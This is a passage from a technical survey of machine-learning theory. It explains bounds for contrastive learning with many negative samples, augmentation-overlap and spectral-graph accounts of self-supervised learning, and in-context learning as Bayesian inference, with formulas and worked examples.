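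Saunshi and colleagues showed that the average vector is a linear function of the features if the normalising constant of the model's probabilities has a particular quadratic form. The quadratic form fitted GPT-2 well, but the linear relation was much looser, leaving 18% to 39% of the average vector's squared length unexplained, depending on the dataset. Even an exact linear relation would not explain why the features do better than the average vector.

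### Examples in the prompt

Language models can also learn a task from labelled examples in a prompt, without any change to their weights or any trained classifier. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Raghunathan, Liang and Ma, 2021) explains this *in-context learning* as inference about a latent concept. The paper assumes that each pretraining document has a hidden concept, which governs the hidden Markov model that generates it. Predicting the next word well then requires inferring the concept from the preceding text, and examples in a prompt provide evidence about it in the same way. Suppose that the right concept starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 and each example is three times as likely under it as under the alternatives. After ten examples the odds are 3¹⁰/1,000, or about 59 to 1. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the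 initial odds against the concept, much as the number of labels needed grows with ln N when a learner chooses from N candidates. Unlike the pretraining documents, a prompt strings together unrelated examples, but the paper proves that the inference still succeeds with enough examples if the concepts are sufficiently distinguishable.

Evidence from trained models depends on how closely their training matches the theory. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025), Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues trained transformers on known mixtures of tasks. A Bayesian model that weighs a memorising strategy against a generalising one predicted the networks' outputs almost perfectly throughout training. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) reported a negative result for large pretrained language models. If the order of the examples carries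 no information, a Bayesian learner's forecast should stay the same on average when it extends the sequence with samples from its own predictions. The language models violated this requirement, and their uncertainty did not shrink with more examples the way Bayesian learning implies. Inference about a latent concept may therefore describe small networks trained on mixtures of tasks well, but describe models trained on ordinary text only roughly.

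## Whether more negative examples help or hurt

Word prediction needs no negative examples, but in contrastive training the designer has to choose how many to use. Arora and colleagues predicted from their theorem that, beyond some number, extra negatives would make the representation worse because more of them would share the class of the positive pair, but practitioners found the opposite. SimCLR, a widely used contrastive method for images, takes its negatives from the other images in the batch, the group of images processed in one training step. Nozawa and Sato (2021), in *Understanding Negative Samples in Instance Discriminative Self-supervised Representation Learning*, pointed out that SimCLR did best on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 with 511 negatives, far more than the theory seemed to allow.

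### Why the first bound explodes

With M negatives per pair, the contrastive loss is

$$L_{un}(f)=\mathbb{E}\,\log\Big(1+\sum_{i=1}^{M}e^{\,f(x)^{\top}(f(x_i^-)-f(x^+))}\Big).$$

If there are C equally likely latent classes, a negative avoids the class of the pair with probability 1 − 1/C. The probability of at least one class collision is therefore

$$\tau_M=1-\left(1-\frac1C\right)^M.$$

With ten equally likely classes, the probability that at least one negative shares the anchor's class is 0.10 for one negative and 0.65 for ten. For 256 negatives, it differs from 1 by about two trillionths.

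The proof for M negatives starts like the one for a single negative, using Jensen's inequality to replace the partner and the negatives with their class means. If no negative collides, the result is the loss of the mean classifier on a task made up of the classes drawn. If even one collides, the proof keeps only a constant from that draw. The supervised loss therefore enters with weight 1 − τ_M, and dividing by this weight gives, up to the generalisation term,

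$$L_{sup}(\hat f)\;\le\;\frac{1}{1-\tau_M}\left(L^{\neq}_{un}(f)+c'\,\frac{M}{C}\,s(f)\right).$$

As before, $L^{\neq}_{un}$ is the loss without the colliding negatives, s(f) is the spread within classes, and c′ is a constant. With ten classes, the factor in front is 1.1 for one negative, 2.9 for ten and 5 × 10¹¹ for 256. A classifier that gives all ten classes equal probability has a loss of log 10 ≈ 2.3, so the bound for 256 negatives is useless. On average, about 26 of the 256 negatives collide. The other 230 still help to separate the classes, but the proof discards them along with the collisions.

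Arora and colleagues also gave a reason, independent of the bound, why more negatives can hurt. Suppose the best available encoder can separate only t clusters of classes. Negatives from the same cluster as the anchor act much like collisions, so performance can start to suffer at around t negatives, even if there are many more classes. In their experiments on CIFAR-100 and Wiki-3029, accuracy first rose with the number of negatives and then stopped improving, which they took as confirmation.

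### Covering every class

Nozawa and Sato changed the proof so that it no longer discards draws with collisions. After the Jensen step, the loss of one draw has the form log(1 + Col + S), where Col is the number of collisions and S is the sum of the terms from the other negatives. This loss is at least log(1 + Col) and at least the supervised loss over the distinct classes drawn, so it is at least half the sum of the two.

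The supervised loss in this argument covers all C classes only if the draw contains every class. The probability of this is the answer to the *coupon collector's problem*, which asks how soon a collector of random coupons owns a full set. If $v_{M+1}$ is the probability that M + 1 random classes include all C, then under conditional independence (CI)

$$L^{\mu}_{sup}(f)\;\le\;\frac{1}{v_{M+1}}\Big(2L_{un}(f)-\mathbb{E}\log(1+\mathrm{Col})\Big).$$

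With ten classes, $v_{M+1}$ is 0.72 for 32 negatives and practically 1 for 256, so the bound no longer grows very large. But fewer than nine negatives cannot cover all ten classes, and the bound is then undefined.

Nozawa and Sato tested SimCLR with the usual altered views of one image, for which conditional independence fails, and added a correction term to the theorem for this case. The term hardly changed with the number of negatives. The accuracy of a linear classifier rose from 82.0% with 31 negatives to 87.7% with 511 on CIFAR-10, and from 57.9% with 127 negatives to 59.5% with 1,023 on CIFAR-100. They also raised the initial learning rate in proportion to the number of negatives plus one, so the gain may not come from the negatives alone.

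Ash, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the Role of Negatives in Contrastive Representation Learning*, found a bound that also works for small M. They fixed the downstream task as telling all C classes apart, whereas the 2019 tasks changed with M. If one set of negatives misses some classes, several sets together will cover them, and the loss over all classes is at most the sum of the losses over the sets. For ten classes, a collector needs about 25 draws on average to see the nine other classes, and twice that number succeeds at least half the time. The factor on the contrastive loss is then

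$$\frac{2}{1-\tau_M}\left\lceil\frac{2(C-1)H_{C-1}}{M}\right\rceil,\qquad H_{C-1}=1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1{C-1}.$$

The brackets mean rounding up. More negatives improve coverage, which lowers the second factor, but they also cause more collisions, which raise the first. The best M under this trade-off is roughly the number of classes. The collision factor is the same as in the 2019 bound, so this bound also becomes extremely large for large M.

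### Which encoder does training choose?

An upper bound on the loss can grow with M even if the true loss does not. To show that the trade-off is real, Ash and colleagues compared two encoders under the hinge loss. The encoder f₁ merges the classes into pairs, so it cannot distinguish the two classes in a pair. The encoder f₂ gives each class its own direction but places its points at two slightly different distances from the origin, such as 0.9 and 1.1.

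With 40 classes and one negative, the contrastive loss is 0.05 for f₁ and at least 0.076 for f₂, so training would pick f₁, the bad encoder. With ten negatives, f₂ has the lower loss, at most 0.29 against 0.40 for f₁. As the number of negatives M grows without limit, the losses approach 1 for f₁ and 1.1 for f₂, so training would again pick f₁. However, a third encoder that maps each class to a single point at distance 1 from the origin, in its own direction, has a lower loss than both for every M. The example therefore shows harm from adding negatives only if the network cannot represent this third encoder or training does not find it.

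In *Do More Negative Samples Necessarily Hurt in Contrastive Learning?* (2022), Awasthi, Dikkala and Kamath studied the encoder that minimises the contrastive loss exactly. They kept CI and assumed that no input belongs to two classes and that all representations have length 1. Under these assumptions, the best encoder maps every input in a class to the same point. Giving a whole class the representation of one randomly chosen member does not raise the loss on average, so at least one member's representation can replace the others without raising it.

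If the classes are also equally likely, the best points $u_1,\dots,u_C$ are as far apart as possible. The squared length of their sum cannot be negative, so the inner products between different points average at least −1/(C − 1). The best encoder gives every pair exactly this value, which is −0.11 for ten classes. This arrangement doesn't depend on M, so the downstream loss doesn't either.

For unequal classes, Awasthi and colleagues only conjectured that more negatives never hurt. In their simulations, 22 of 28 curves of downstream loss fell steadily as the number of negatives M grew, and they suspect that numerical error explains the other six. They also argued against reading the earlier bounds as predictions, because the contrastive loss grows roughly like log M even for the best encoder, while a constant representation achieves a supervised loss of log C. A bound that multiplies the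 contrastive loss can therefore grow even if the classifier gets no worse.

### Experiments with pairs from the true classes

SimCLR's usual settings tie the number of negatives to the batch size, since a batch of B pairs supplies 2B − 2 negatives for each example. Ash and colleagues varied the number of negatives separately by drawing M of them at random from each batch. They trained a simple word-averaging encoder on Wiki-3029, drawing positive pairs from the same article as the theory prescribes. With the batch size fixed at 1,000 pairs, accuracy rose quickly up to about 50 negatives and declined slowly once the number of negatives passed an optimum. This optimum was higher when there were more articles.

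They then used the labels to remove collisions. With 200 articles and 1,000 negatives, about five negatives collide on average, and removing them raised accuracy by 1.5%. Collisions therefore do some harm, but far less than the factor in the bound suggests. Even without collisions, accuracy still fell slightly for very large M, so collisions can't be the only cause of the decline.

The results on images conflict. With pairs from the same class and no altered views, Ash and colleagues found that M had almost no effect on photographs of house numbers. Awasthi and colleagues reported that accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose steadily as M increased from 1 to 512. Bao, Nagano and Nozawa (2021), in *On the Surrogate Gap between Contrastive and Supervised Losses*, found that accuracy fell with M on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 but improved or levelled off on Wiki-3029. The supervised loss on the images did not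 get much worse, so part of the fall in accuracy may come from the difference between loss and accuracy. Awasthi and colleagues also noted that the declines in the 2019 paper and in Ash's experiments were only 1–2%, which training noise might explain.

### Negatives as an estimate of the class centres

Bao and colleagues removed the multiplying factor altogether. For representations of length at most 1 and equally likely classes, they proved that

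$$L^{\mu}_{sup}(f)\;\le\;L_{un}(f)+\log\frac CM+2\log\cosh(1).$$

The term log(C/M) corrects for scale, since one loss compares x with C class means and the other with M negatives. The last term is 0.87 and does not shrink as M grows. A lower bound of the same form also holds, so the two losses must rise and fall roughly together for every M.

Zhang, Wang and Wang (2025), in *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning*, made the remaining error vanish. They use representations of length 1, leave the positive pair out of the denominator, and replace the sums in both denominators with averages, which changes each loss only by a constant. The losses then split into two parts:

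$$\bar L_{un}(f)=-\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)^{\top}f(x^+)\big]+\mathbb{E}\log\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}e^{f(x)^{\top}f(x_i^-)},$$

$$\bar L^{\mu}_{sup}(f)=-\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)^{\top}\mu_y\big]+\mathbb{E}\log\frac1C\sum_{c=1}^{C}e^{f(x)^{\top}\mu_c}.$$

Here y is the class of x. Conditional independence makes the first parts equal, because the average of f(x⁺) given x is the class mean $\mu_y$.

For the second parts, Jensen's inequality allows us to replace each negative with the mean of its class, since the logarithm of a sum of exponentials is convex. This can only lower the contrastive loss. What remains is an average over M randomly drawn class means, where the supervised loss has the average over all C. The negatives thus act as a random sample for estimating the supervised denominator, which is called a *Monte Carlo* estimate. Zhang and colleagues bound its error by e/√M, so that

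$$\bar L^{\mu}_{sup}(f)\;\le\;\bar L_{un}(f)+\frac{e}{\sqrt M}.$$

The 1/√M rate comes from sampling error. Each term in the average lies between 1/e and e, so the average of M terms typically differs from its expected value by an amount proportional to 1/√M. Taking the logarithm multiplies this error by at most a constant. The bound is loose because errors in opposite directions largely cancel in the expected logarithm. A direct calculation shows that the remaining error is below 3/M.

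Collisions, where a negative example comes from x's own class, do no harm in this argument. The supervised denominator also contains that class's mean, so with ten classes, about one in ten negatives in a representative sample should come from x's class. The 2019 proof treated these draws as wasted.

The table compares the bounds for ten equally likely classes. The factor multiplies the contrastive loss, and the added error is what remains after correcting for scale. The factor for the 2019 theorem also includes the coverage probability, which extends the theorem to all ten classes.

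| Bound | Factor | 1 negative | 10 negatives | 256 negatives | Added error, 256 negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues | $1/\big((1-\tau_M)v_{M+1}\big)$ | no bound | 1,400 | 5 × 10¹¹ | none |
| Nozawa and Sato | $2/v_{M+1}$ | no bound | 1,000 | 2 | none |
| Ash and colleagues | $\frac{2}{1-\tau_M}\lceil 2(C-1)H_{C-1}/M\rceil$ | 113 | 34 | 10¹² | none |
| Bao and colleagues | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.87 |
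| Zhang and colleagues | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.17 |

On the rescaled loss, an encoder that sends everything to one point scores 0, and the best possible encoder for ten classes scores about −0.93. An error of 0.87 covers almost this whole range, whereas 0.17 is small enough for a useful guarantee. With ten negatives, e/√M is 0.86, so the advantage over Bao and colleagues appears only with more than ten negatives. Practical methods also divide the similarities by a temperature, which was 0.5 in Nozawa and Sato's experiments. Lower temperatures widen the range of the exponentials, and the constant in front of 1/√M then grows exponentially.

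All five bounds in the table assume CI, but only some of them get worse with large M. The false prediction that large M hurts therefore came from how the proof handled collisions, so the success of large M in practice is not evidence for or against CI.

### Negatives that are reused within a batch

The theorems above also assume that each pair comes with its own fresh negatives, but SimCLR reuses the images of a batch as negatives for one another. van Elst and Ghoshdastidar (2024), in *Tight PAC-Bayesian Risk Certificates for Contrastive Learning*, account for this reuse. A PAC-Bayesian bound concerns a probability distribution Q over network weights. With n independent samples and a loss scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the expected loss exceeds the training loss by at most

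$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\log(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{2n}}$$

with probability at least 1 − δ. The term KL(Q‖P) measures how far Q has moved from a distribution P that was fixed before seeing the data.

If the negatives come from the same batch, only whole batches are independent. With 50,000 pairs in batches of 250, the simplest remedy is to count each batch as one sample, which leaves 200 samples and makes this error roughly 16 times as large. Larger batches supply more negatives but leave fewer independent samples, so more negatives can weaken a guarantee even apart from class collisions. Van Elst and Ghoshdastidar reduced this effect by analyzing the dependence more carefully, and obtained much tighter bounds than earlier ones on CIFAR-10.

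The bound on the downstream loss also does not assume that the two views of an image are independent given their class. It requires only that both views belong to the same class, which is far easier to satisfy with crops and colour changes.

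## Two augmented views of one image

Two altered views of one photograph nearly always belong to the same class, but most contrastive theorems also require the views to be conditionally independent given that class, and crops violate this badly. Suppose half the cars in a dataset are red and half are blue. If one crop shows red paint, the other almost certainly will too, so given the class "car", both crops are red with probability about 0.5. Under conditional independence, the probability would be 0.25. The crops also share the car's shape, the street behind it and the weather.

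Zhang and colleagues tried to measure the violation on CIFAR-10, using similarities between representations from a trained SimCLR encoder as stand-ins for probabilities. Two views of one image occurred together 3.83 times as often as they would if CI held. The figure is rough because contrastive training itself makes such pairs similar.

### The photograph as its own latent class

Given the source photograph $\bar x$, the two views are independent by construction, because the method draws the two alterations separately:

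$$P(x,x^+\mid\bar x)=\mathcal A(x\mid\bar x)\,\mathcal A(x^+\mid\bar x).$$

Here $\mathcal A(\cdot\mid\bar x)$ is the distribution of views of $\bar x$. The lemma of Arora and colleagues therefore holds exactly if every photograph counts as its own latent class. But, as with the finer classes for film reviews, it then bounds only the error in telling one photograph's views from another's. HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss*, consider the source image too complex to serve as the hidden variable in the earlier theorems.

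The finer latent classes of *Non-negative Contrastive Learning* lie between the label and the photograph, and the paper also works out what a linear probe can do with them. Its method sets negative coordinates of the representation to zero. If the encoder has one coordinate per latent class, and every latent class has at least one input that belongs to it alone, the best encoder is, up to the order of the coordinates,

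$$\phi_c(x)=\frac{P(c\mid x)}{\sqrt{P(c)}}.$$

If each latent class belongs to exactly one label, a linear probe can add up the posteriors of the classes within each label and reach the lowest possible error. A linear probe failed on the four crossed clusters in the plane, but it can classify them here because each cluster has its own axis.

As with Lee and colleagues' hidden variables, finer latent classes require more labels. Suppose every input belongs to exactly one latent class, so its representation has a single non-zero coordinate. If hatchbacks and vans are different latent classes, their representations are at right angles, and a probe trained on labelled hatchbacks learns nothing about vans. With 50 latent classes under each label, the probe needs at least 50 labelled examples per label. CI still fails with classes as fine as red hatchbacks, because two crops of one photograph share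 a background that other photographs in the class lack. If we refine the classes until CI holds exactly, each photograph is its own class and labels no longer carry over to new photographs.

Real encoders cannot reach that extreme. An encoder with 2,048 coordinates cannot give each of ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs its own axis, so it has to place some of them close together. Learning from few labels depends on whether those photographs belong to the same class.

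### What the bound gains without CI

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Chaos Is a Ladder*, dropped CI and assumed only that two views of an image have the same label. Zhang and colleagues, in the extended version of that work, allow the labels to differ with probability α. As in the Monte Carlo argument of the previous section, representations have length 1 and both losses are rescaled. The similarity between x and its partner splits into two parts:

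$$f(x)^{\top}f(x^+)=f(x)^{\top}\mu_y+f(x)^{\top}\big(f(x^+)-\mu_y\big).$$

Here $\mu_y$ is the mean representation of the class of x. The last term averages to zero under CI. Without CI, we know only that it is at most the distance between the partner and the class mean, because f(x) has length 1. The bound therefore acquires a term for the spread within classes:

$$\bar L^{\mu}_{sup}(f)\;\le\;\bar L_{un}(f)+2\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(f(x)\mid y)}+4\sqrt{\alpha}+\frac{e}{\sqrt M}.$$

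Var(f(x) | y) is the average squared distance of a representation from its class mean. It can be as large as 1, and the spread term is then 2, more than twice the range of the rescaled loss for ten classes.

### Lowest loss, chance accuracy

Wang and colleagues constructed a case in which the encoder is useless, which a loose bound alone would not show. They started from Wang and Isola's description of contrastive learning, which splits the loss into two goals. *Alignment* means that two views of one image have the same representation. *Uniformity* means that the representations of different images spread evenly over the sphere of vectors of length 1.

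If the alterations are so slight that no two images can produce the same view, an encoder can map all views of an image to one point and place that point anywhere on the sphere. If it places the points at random, regardless of class, alignment is perfect, and with many images so is uniformity. But every region of the sphere then contains about the same share of each class, so a classifier that assigns regions to classes does hardly better than guessing, which gives 10% accuracy for ten classes.

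Under these slight alterations, the random scatter would even have a lower loss than an ideal encoder. With 128 coordinates and many negatives, the scatter has a rescaled contrastive loss of about −1.00, because two random points have a similarity near zero. The encoder that Awasthi and colleagues proved optimal under CI, which maps each class to its own well-separated point, has a loss of −0.93 for ten classes, because a tenth of the negatives map to the same point as x. The loss function is essentially the same as in their setting, and only the way the pairs are formed has changed.

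The example also rules out the common explanation that contrastive learning works by making the encoder ignore crops and colour changes, because the scattered encoder ignores them completely and still doesn't make learning from few labels easier.

### Chains of overlapping views

Contrastive methods alter images far more aggressively than supervised training does, and Wang and colleagues attribute their success to this. A random crop may show only a wheel, and the wheels of two different cars can look the same. Wang and colleagues call this *augmentation overlap*. Training pulls the representation of the wheel crop towards those of other views of both cars, so the representations of the two cars move closer together without any label linking them.

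This can be made precise with an augmentation graph, whose nodes are the training images. An edge joins two images if some alteration of one gives the same view as some alteration of the other. The assumption that replaces conditional independence is that the images of each class form a connected graph, though not every pair has to share a view. For example, one car may share a wheel crop with a second, and the second may share a headlight crop with a third. If alignment is perfect, all three cars have the same representation, even though the first and third share no view. The same holds across the whole class, so the spread within it is zero.

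Alignment is never perfect in practice. Suppose that the representations of any positive pair are at most ε apart, and that a chain of at most D positive pairs connects any two members of a class. Two members are then at most Dε apart, and the bound of Zhang and colleagues becomes

$$\bar L^{\mu}_{sup}(f)\;\le\;\bar L_{un}(f)+2D\varepsilon+4\sqrt{\alpha}+\frac{e}{\sqrt M}.$$

With fairly favourable values (chains of three pairs, ε = 0.05, labels that differ in 1% of pairs, and 4,096 negatives), the three terms are 0.30, 0.40 and 0.04, which add up to 0.74. The ideal encoder for ten classes has a contrastive loss of −0.93, so the bound guarantees only that its classification loss is at most about −0.2, compared with 0 for an encoder that sends every image to the same point.

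Much of this gap comes from loose steps in the proof. Two class means are at most 2 apart, and the labels of a pair differ with probability α, so averaging the distances directly gives 2α instead of 4√α. The chain then contributes Dε instead of 2Dε. These changes reduce the total from 0.74 to 0.21 and improve the guaranteed loss to about −0.7.

The assumptions are harder to fix. Every positive pair has to be within distance ε, but training lowers only an average over pairs, and one badly aligned pair can break a chain. Rare and frequent overlaps also count equally in the graph. If a single blurry crop could come from either a cat image or a dog image, perfect alignment would merge the two classes completely, even if that crop were very rare.

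### How strong the alterations should be

The theory predicts that accuracy first rises and then falls as alterations become stronger. Weak alterations leave the images of a class unconnected, while very strong ones connect different classes. Zhang and colleagues tested this on artificial data, with 5,000 training points around opposite poles of a sphere, one class per pole. They shifted each point at random by an amount that grew with the strength r. Accuracy peaked at r = 0.5, where the points of each class formed one connected graph and no edges linked the classes. It fell to 50% once the two graphs joined.

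For photographs, they trained on CIFAR-10 with random crops of different sizes. They could not search all possible views for exact matches, so they drew an edge between two images whenever their closest views were nearly the same in a pretrained network's representation.

| Share of the picture that a crop keeps | Accuracy of a linear classifier | Edges between images |
|---|---|---|
| 99–100% | 25% | almost none |
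| 8–100% | 75% | 96.4% within a class |
| 1–3% | 29% | 87.6% between classes |

If edges joined CIFAR-10 images at random, about 90% would run between classes, so the edges from the smallest crops carry almost no information about class. But a crop of 1–3% contains only 10 to 31 of the 1,024 pixels, and any theory would predict poor results from so few. The first row is better evidence, because crops that keep 99% of the picture preserve everything about the class and accuracy is still only 25%. This agrees with the counterexample above, although a network could also fail here because simple cues are enough to match the views.

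Having more images also reduces the strength of alteration needed to form a connected graph, because the data are denser. Zhang and colleagues derived the required strength for randomly placed points altered by random noise. In their formula, this effect almost disappears in high dimensions. With 1,000 dimensions, a hundredfold increase in the number of images lowers the required strength by less than 1%. They conclude that noise strong enough to connect real images would also change their class, which fits the use of crops and colour changes in practice.

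### Judging an encoder without labels

Wang and colleagues used the overlap idea to develop a measure of quality that needs no labels. They alter each image several times, compute the representations of all the views and find each view's nearest neighbour. The *average confusion ratio* (ACR) is the share of views whose nearest neighbour comes from a different image. A high ACR means that views of different images overlap.

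ACR alone does not predict accuracy, since it keeps rising with crop strength after accuracy has begun to fall. Wang and colleagues therefore compare its value before and after training:

$$\mathrm{ARC}=\frac{1-\mathrm{ACR}_{final}}{1-\mathrm{ACR}_{initial}}.$$

Suppose a training run starts with 60% confusion and ends with 10%. Its ARC is 0.9/0.4 = 2.25. A run with very weak crops might start at 5% and end at zero, which gives an ARC of 1.05. ARC is high when the task is hard at first and the network learns to solve it. When Wang and colleagues varied the crop strength on three image datasets, ARC rose and fell with accuracy, both for SimCLR and for BYOL, a method without negative examples.

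Zhang and colleagues made the measure less sensitive to outliers by comparing average distances instead of nearest neighbours. Across 33 settings of the alterations on CIFAR-10, its correlation with linear accuracy was 0.954, compared with 0.905 for a rival measure that trains a classifier to recognise rotations from the frozen representation. The contrastive loss itself barely predicted accuracy. In most settings it stayed between 4.8 and 5.0 while accuracy ranged from 40% to 80%, so no bound of the form "low contrastive loss implies low classification loss" can distinguish these encoders.

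The success of ARC does not quite confirm the theorem behind it. If alignment merged all images of a class into one point, a view's nearest neighbour would usually come from a different image, and the final ACR would be close to 1. In the accurate encoders of Wang and colleagues, it was close to 0. Good encoders thus keep images of a class near each other but distinguishable, so any explanation must allow for partial clustering.

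### Weighted links and the spectral loss

HaoChen and colleagues treat links as a matter of degree. The nodes of their augmentation graph are views, not images, and the edge between two views has the weight

$$w_{xx'}=\mathbb E_{\bar x}\big[\mathcal A(x\mid\bar x)\,\mathcal A(x'\mid\bar x)\big],$$

which is the probability of drawing x and x′ as a positive pair. A rare cross between a cat and a dog therefore receives a small weight instead of merging the classes.

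They also differ from Wang and colleagues by including in the graph all views of all images that could occur. They expect a graph built from a finite training set to have almost no connections between images, since two training photographs almost never produce the same view. In the larger graph, two very different French bulldogs may be connected through many intermediate bulldogs, most of which nobody has photographed. The network sees only the training images, so the argument relies on it generalizing to the images in between.

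Let $w_x$ be the total weight of the edges at x, and let $\bar A$ be the matrix with entries $w_{xx'}/\sqrt{w_xw_{x'}}$. *Spectral clustering*, a classical method for splitting a graph into groups, uses the leading eigenvectors of this matrix. An eigenvector is a vector that the matrix only stretches, and its eigenvalue is the stretching factor. The matrix has a row for every possible view, so nobody could store it. HaoChen and colleagues showed that a network can find the same vectors by minimising the *spectral contrastive loss*

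$$L(f)=-2\,\mathbb E\big[f(x)^{\top}f(x^+)\big]+\mathbb E\big[(f(x)^{\top}f(x^-))^2\big].$$

The derivation takes one line. Let F be the matrix with rows $\sqrt{w_x}\,f(x)$, and expand the squared difference between $\bar A$ and $FF^{\top}$:

$$\sum_{x,x'}\Big(\frac{w_{xx'}}{\sqrt{w_xw_{x'}}}-\sqrt{w_xw_{x'}}\,f(x)^{\top}f(x')\Big)^2=\text{const}-2\,\mathbb E\big[f(x)^{\top}f(x^+)\big]+\mathbb E\big[(f(x)^{\top}f(x^-))^2\big].$$

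The weights $w_{xx'}$ turn the middle term into an average over positive pairs, and the products $w_xw_{x'}$ turn the last one into an average over independent views. Minimising the loss therefore approximates $\bar A$ as closely as d coordinates allow. By a standard theorem of linear algebra, the best approximation keeps the d largest eigenvalues and their eigenvectors. The network recovers these eigenvectors only up to a rotation and a rescaling of each view, but neither changes the predictions a linear classifier can make.

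On benchmark image datasets, encoders trained with this loss matched or outperformed several strong methods when evaluated with linear probes. They did about as well as SimCLR without needing large batches. The loss is therefore practical, but these results do not show that real images form the kind of graph the theorem requires.

### Two cats and two dogs

Four pictures show which information the leading eigenvectors retain. Treat each picture as one node, standing for all its views. Let a be the normalised weight of a picture with itself, b the weight between two pictures of one class, and c the weight between a cat and a dog. Each row of the matrix sums to one, so a + b + 2c = 1:

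$$\bar A=\begin{pmatrix}a&b&c&c\\ b&a&c&c\\ c&c&a&b\\ c&c&b&a\end{pmatrix}.$$

The constant vector (1, 1, 1, 1) has eigenvalue 1 and carries no information. The class vector (1, 1, −1, −1) has eigenvalue a + b − 2c. The vectors (1, −1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, −1), which separate the two cats and the two dogs, respectively, both have eigenvalue a − b. An encoder with two coordinates keeps the constant vector and the one with the next-largest eigenvalue. That is the class vector when a + b − 2c > a − b, which simplifies to b > c.

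| Weights | Eigenvalue of the class vector | Eigenvalue of the vectors for single pictures | Kept in two coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.6, b = 0.3, c = 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.30 | the class |
| a = 0.88, b = 0.02, c = 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.86 | which picture it is |

A positive pair crosses between cats and dogs with probability 2c = 0.1 in both rows, so the labels are equally consistent. With b = 0.3, the two cats have the same representation, and one labelled cat and one labelled dog are enough to classify all four pictures. With b = 0.02, two coordinates don't capture the class, and adding a third doesn't help. Up to scale, the cats lie at (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0), and the dogs at (1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, −1). The two cats and the two dogs have the same midpoint, so no linear boundary separates them.

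A random walk on the graph connects this to CI. The walk starts at the first cat and repeatedly moves to a random partner. With b = 0.3, after three steps it is at the first cat with probability 39%, at the second with 36%, and at each dog with 12%. The two cats are almost equally likely, so the start and the end are almost independent given the class. HaoChen and colleagues describe their assumption in terms of such a walk, which need not satisfy CI after one step but has to mix within a class before it mixes across all images. With b = 0.02, the walk is still at the first cat with probability 70% after three steps, and each dog, at 12%, is likelier than the second cat, at 6%.

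### The guarantee and its price in labels

The proof of the general theorem measures how much of the label the leading eigenvectors can miss. Write g for the vector with 1 for every cat and 0 for every dog, and $\gamma_i$ for the i-th largest eigenvalue. If all views are equally likely, the quadratic form of the graph measures how often a positive pair crosses between the classes:

$$g^{\top}(I-\bar A)\,g=\frac N2\,P(y\neq y^+),$$

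where N is the number of views. A linear probe on d coordinates can reproduce the part of g that lies in the d leading eigenvectors. Each unit of squared length outside them adds at least $1-\gamma_{d+1}$ to the left-hand side, so the mean squared error of the best probe is at most

$$\frac{P(y\neq y^+)}{2\,(1-\gamma_{d+1})}.$$

With two coordinates, weights of b = 0.3 give a bound of 0.1/(2 × 0.7) = 0.07, and weights of b = 0.02 give 0.1/(2 × 0.14) = 0.36. Always predicting ½ already gives an error of 0.25, so the second bound is useless.

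To state the result without eigenvalues, HaoChen and colleagues use the *conductance* of a group of views, the probability that a positive pair that starts in the group ends outside it. Divide all views into i groups so that the leakiest group leaks as little as possible, and call its conductance $\rho_i$. If the graph has m tightly connected clusters, $\rho_m$ is small, while $\rho_{m+1}$ is much larger because any division into m + 1 groups has to cut through a cluster. Let α now be the error of the best classifier that sees a single view, and C the number of classes. If d ≥ 2C and the network can represent a minimiser of the loss, a linear probe on that minimiser has an error of at most

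$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{\alpha}{\rho_{\lfloor d/2\rfloor}^{2}}\right),$$

where the probe's prediction for an image is the majority vote over its views.

Ignoring hidden constants, an error of α = 0.001 and a conductance of 0.1 give a bound of 0.1, but α = 0.01 gives a bound of 1, which is uninformative. For the bound to be useful, connections between classes must therefore be much weaker than connections within them. The representation must also have more than twice as many coordinates as there are clusters. The clusters need not match the labels, since a downstream task can group them in any way. The theorem therefore allows a class to consist of several unconnected clusters, which the assumption of Wang and colleagues does not.

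HaoChen and colleagues proved that the assumptions hold when a smooth map generates the inputs from a mixture of Gaussian clusters and each view is made by adding a little random noise. Two points in the same cluster can be much further apart than the centres of two clusters, so grouping inputs by distance would fail, but chains of small steps through the dense parts of each cluster still connect its points. The conditional independence assumption is useless for this example, because the two views are almost the same point.

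With finite data, the theorem adds terms for the unlabelled and the labelled examples. As in the earlier theorems, the search through network weights affects only the unlabelled term. The labelled term is

$$C\,B\,\sqrt{\frac{d}{n_2}},\qquad B\ge\frac{2(d+1)}{\gamma_d},$$

where n₂ is the number of labels and B limits the size of the probe's weights. For ten classes, the theorem requires at least 42 coordinates. Even if we set the hidden constant and $\gamma_d$ to 1, reducing this term to 0.1 takes about three billion labels. The formula is therefore no explanation for learning from five examples per class. The four pictures come closer, because there one label per class is enough when the two cats coincide.

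### Hidden patches as implicit positive pairs

Overlap can also explain pretext tasks that never compare two views. A *masked autoencoder* encodes the visible patches of an image and uses a decoder to predict the hidden ones. Zhang, Wang and Wang (2022) noted in *How Mask Matters* that the visible parts of two different images can have the same hidden target. If the missing patch is the same wheel in two photographs of cars, the network has to give the same output for both, so the two visible parts act as a positive pair.

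A short calculation shows how the prediction loss enforces this. Let h(x₁) be the network's output for the visible part x₁, and suppose that outputs and targets have length 1. The squared error is then $2-2\,\mathbb E[h(x_1)^{\top}x_2]$. Let m(x₂) be the average output over all visible parts that can occur with the target x₂. Since $2u^{\top}v\le\|u\|^2+\|v\|^2$ for any two vectors,

$$2\,\mathbb E[h(x_1)^{\top}x_2]=2\,\mathbb E[m(x_2)^{\top}x_2]\le\mathbb E\|m(x_2)\|^2+1=\mathbb E[h(x_1)^{\top}h(x_1^+)]+1,$$

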